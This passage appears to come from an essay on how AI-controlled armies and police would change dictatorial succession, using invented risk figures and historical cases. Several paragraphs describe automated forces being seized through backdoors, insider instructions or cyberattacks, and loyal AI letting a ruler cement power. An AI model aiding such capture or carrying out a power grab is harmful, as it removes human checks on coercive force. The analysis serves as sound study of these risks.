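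With automated forces, the army would have been a much weaker counterbalance to the police. When To Lam handed the presidency to an army general, Luong Cuong, that October, he gave up a largely ceremonial post. If the forces had been automated, he would have given up command of the army, and he would probably have refused or demanded a change in the software first.

### A safer ruler with less reason to name an heir

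Automation could also affect the succession long before the vacancy. Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016) argues that a ruler who can repress cheaply and reliably with machines no longer has to buy the loyalty of the people who keep him in office. If so, elites become less dangerous to him, which weakens one of his main reasons for naming an heir.

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose, as before, that elites have a 4 percent chance each year of overthrowing a ruler who has no heir, and that naming an heir halves this risk but adds a 1 percent risk from the heir. If the security forces answer to the ruler personally, the risk from elites falls to 1 percent. Naming an heir again halves that risk, to 0.5 percent, but adds a 0.5 percent risk from the heir.

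| | Yearly risk without an heir | Yearly risk with an heir | Ten-year survival without an heir | Ten-year survival with an heir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human forces | 4% | 2% + 1% = 3% | 66% | 74% |
| Forces that obey the ruler | 1% | 0.5% + 0.5% = 1% | 90% | 90% |

Naming an heir makes the ruler safer when the security forces are human but makes no difference when they are automated, so a ruler with automated forces has no security motive to name one. With automated forces, even a perfectly loyal heir would raise the ruler's chance of lasting ten years by only about 5 percentage points, from 90 to 95 percent, compared with about 15 points with human forces.

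The ruler still dies eventually. If he has a 5 percent chance of dying naturally each year, the probability that he dies in office within ten years is 34 percent if elites have a 4 percent chance of removing him each year, and 38 percent if they have a 1 percent chance. With fewer coups, more rulers stay in power until they die. The economist Bryan Caplan has suggested that technology could ease the succession problem by greatly extending dictators' lives, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. Longer lives would make successions rarer, but the regime would go longer without practice between them.

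The half point for the heir is the least certain number. An heir with a key could take full control in a minute, so a cautious ruler might name an heir and withhold the key. This would reassure the elites at little risk to the ruler, because the heir could not turn the machines on him. But the heir would have to get the key from somebody else on the day the ruler died.

The 1 percent may also be too low, because the administrators who run the system are a new danger. If they added 3 percentage points a year, the ruler would be no safer than before. *Coups* (2025), a journal article, finds in a theoretical model that coups are likely when a leader depends on a small or middling group whose members get little from supporting him. A ruler who used automation to shrink his circle from large to middling could therefore make a coup more likely. He would be safe only if the remaining members were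 well rewarded or had no access to the machines.

### Whether automation would calm or sharpen the struggle

A handover could be calmer with AI-controlled forces because they would obey whoever was certified as the successor. Kim Jong Un needed two years and several purges to gain secure control of men who had served his father. With machines, an update would accomplish the same thing. Ambitious generals would have no regiments to bring over, so they would have little reason to compete. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a dictator could use totally loyal drones and robots to put down uprisings and cement his power. A successor who received them intact would start with the same advantage.

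The same work also sets out the opposite case, that automated militaries could make coups more likely because someone could take them over through political subversion, a backdoor, an insider's instructions or a cyberattack. A coup would then need far fewer people. The winner would also gain more power. When soldiers were human, a defeated contender could hope that friends in the army would protect him, and a victor had to keep his supporters content. Forethought points out that a victor with enough loyal AI systems could replace even his closest allies.

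In Gordon Tullock's standard model of contests, two equal rivals each put in effort worth a quarter of the difference between what winning and losing are worth to them. In a succession, that effort consists of bribes, arrests and risks. If automation doubles the difference from 8 to 16, because the loser now loses everything, each rival's effort rises from 2 to 4.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because AI agents may act in ways a regime can neither predict nor punish and because automation will create many redundant, disaffected citizens. The claim about agents applies to systems far more independent than a drone that checks a signature. It matters more if rulers rely on AI to interpret their orders, which they could hardly avoid with an AI police force.

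Both arguments assume a single system whose control passes intact from one person to another. China's surveillance and coercive forces answer to many local and central bodies, so one certificate would not transfer them all. A successor would inherit only the parts whose administrators recognized him. A usurper who captured one system would not control the rest, and a loser might keep enough force to bargain. Fragmentation would make a struggle slower and less final, though it could also leave two armed camps. Separately owned systems may also have the same flaws. Forethought warns that if one company's AI designs most military systems, they may reuse so much software that a few flaws would compromise the majority.

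Machines also need people to charge, arm and repair them. In Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian security officers had no desire to fight Wagner mercenaries* (2023), published just after the mutiny, a former police and intelligence officer said that Wagner depended entirely on the Defence Ministry for ammunition and that its march had looked like a gamble. Technicians and depot managers could waver as officers do now, by working slowly or losing a shipment. A successor would still have to win them over, which weakens the promise that obedience is inherited along with the machines. These workers would do less to restrain a quick seizure. Andropov's succession took only two days, and charged drones with full magazines could probably hold a capital for that long without much help. Maintenance crews would matter more during consolidation, when the new leader needed the machines every day.

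The two arguments differ most clearly when orders conflict. If everyone accepts the same successor, as China's leadership did in 2012, automation would make a smooth transfer slightly smoother. If the succession is disputed, the machines' obedience makes matters worse, because each side needs only to get them to accept its order, and they will then carry it out at full strength.

The outcome would depend on the rule engineers had already written for conflicting orders. In August 1991 the Soviet vice president claimed Gorbachev's powers, while Yeltsin issued decrees claiming command of Soviet forces on Russian territory. Machines programmed to obey the acting Soviet president would probably have taken the parliament. Machines programmed to stop when two authorities disagreed would have stood still, and the coup would have failed sooner. Machines programmed to follow the latest valid order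 might have changed sides with every decree.
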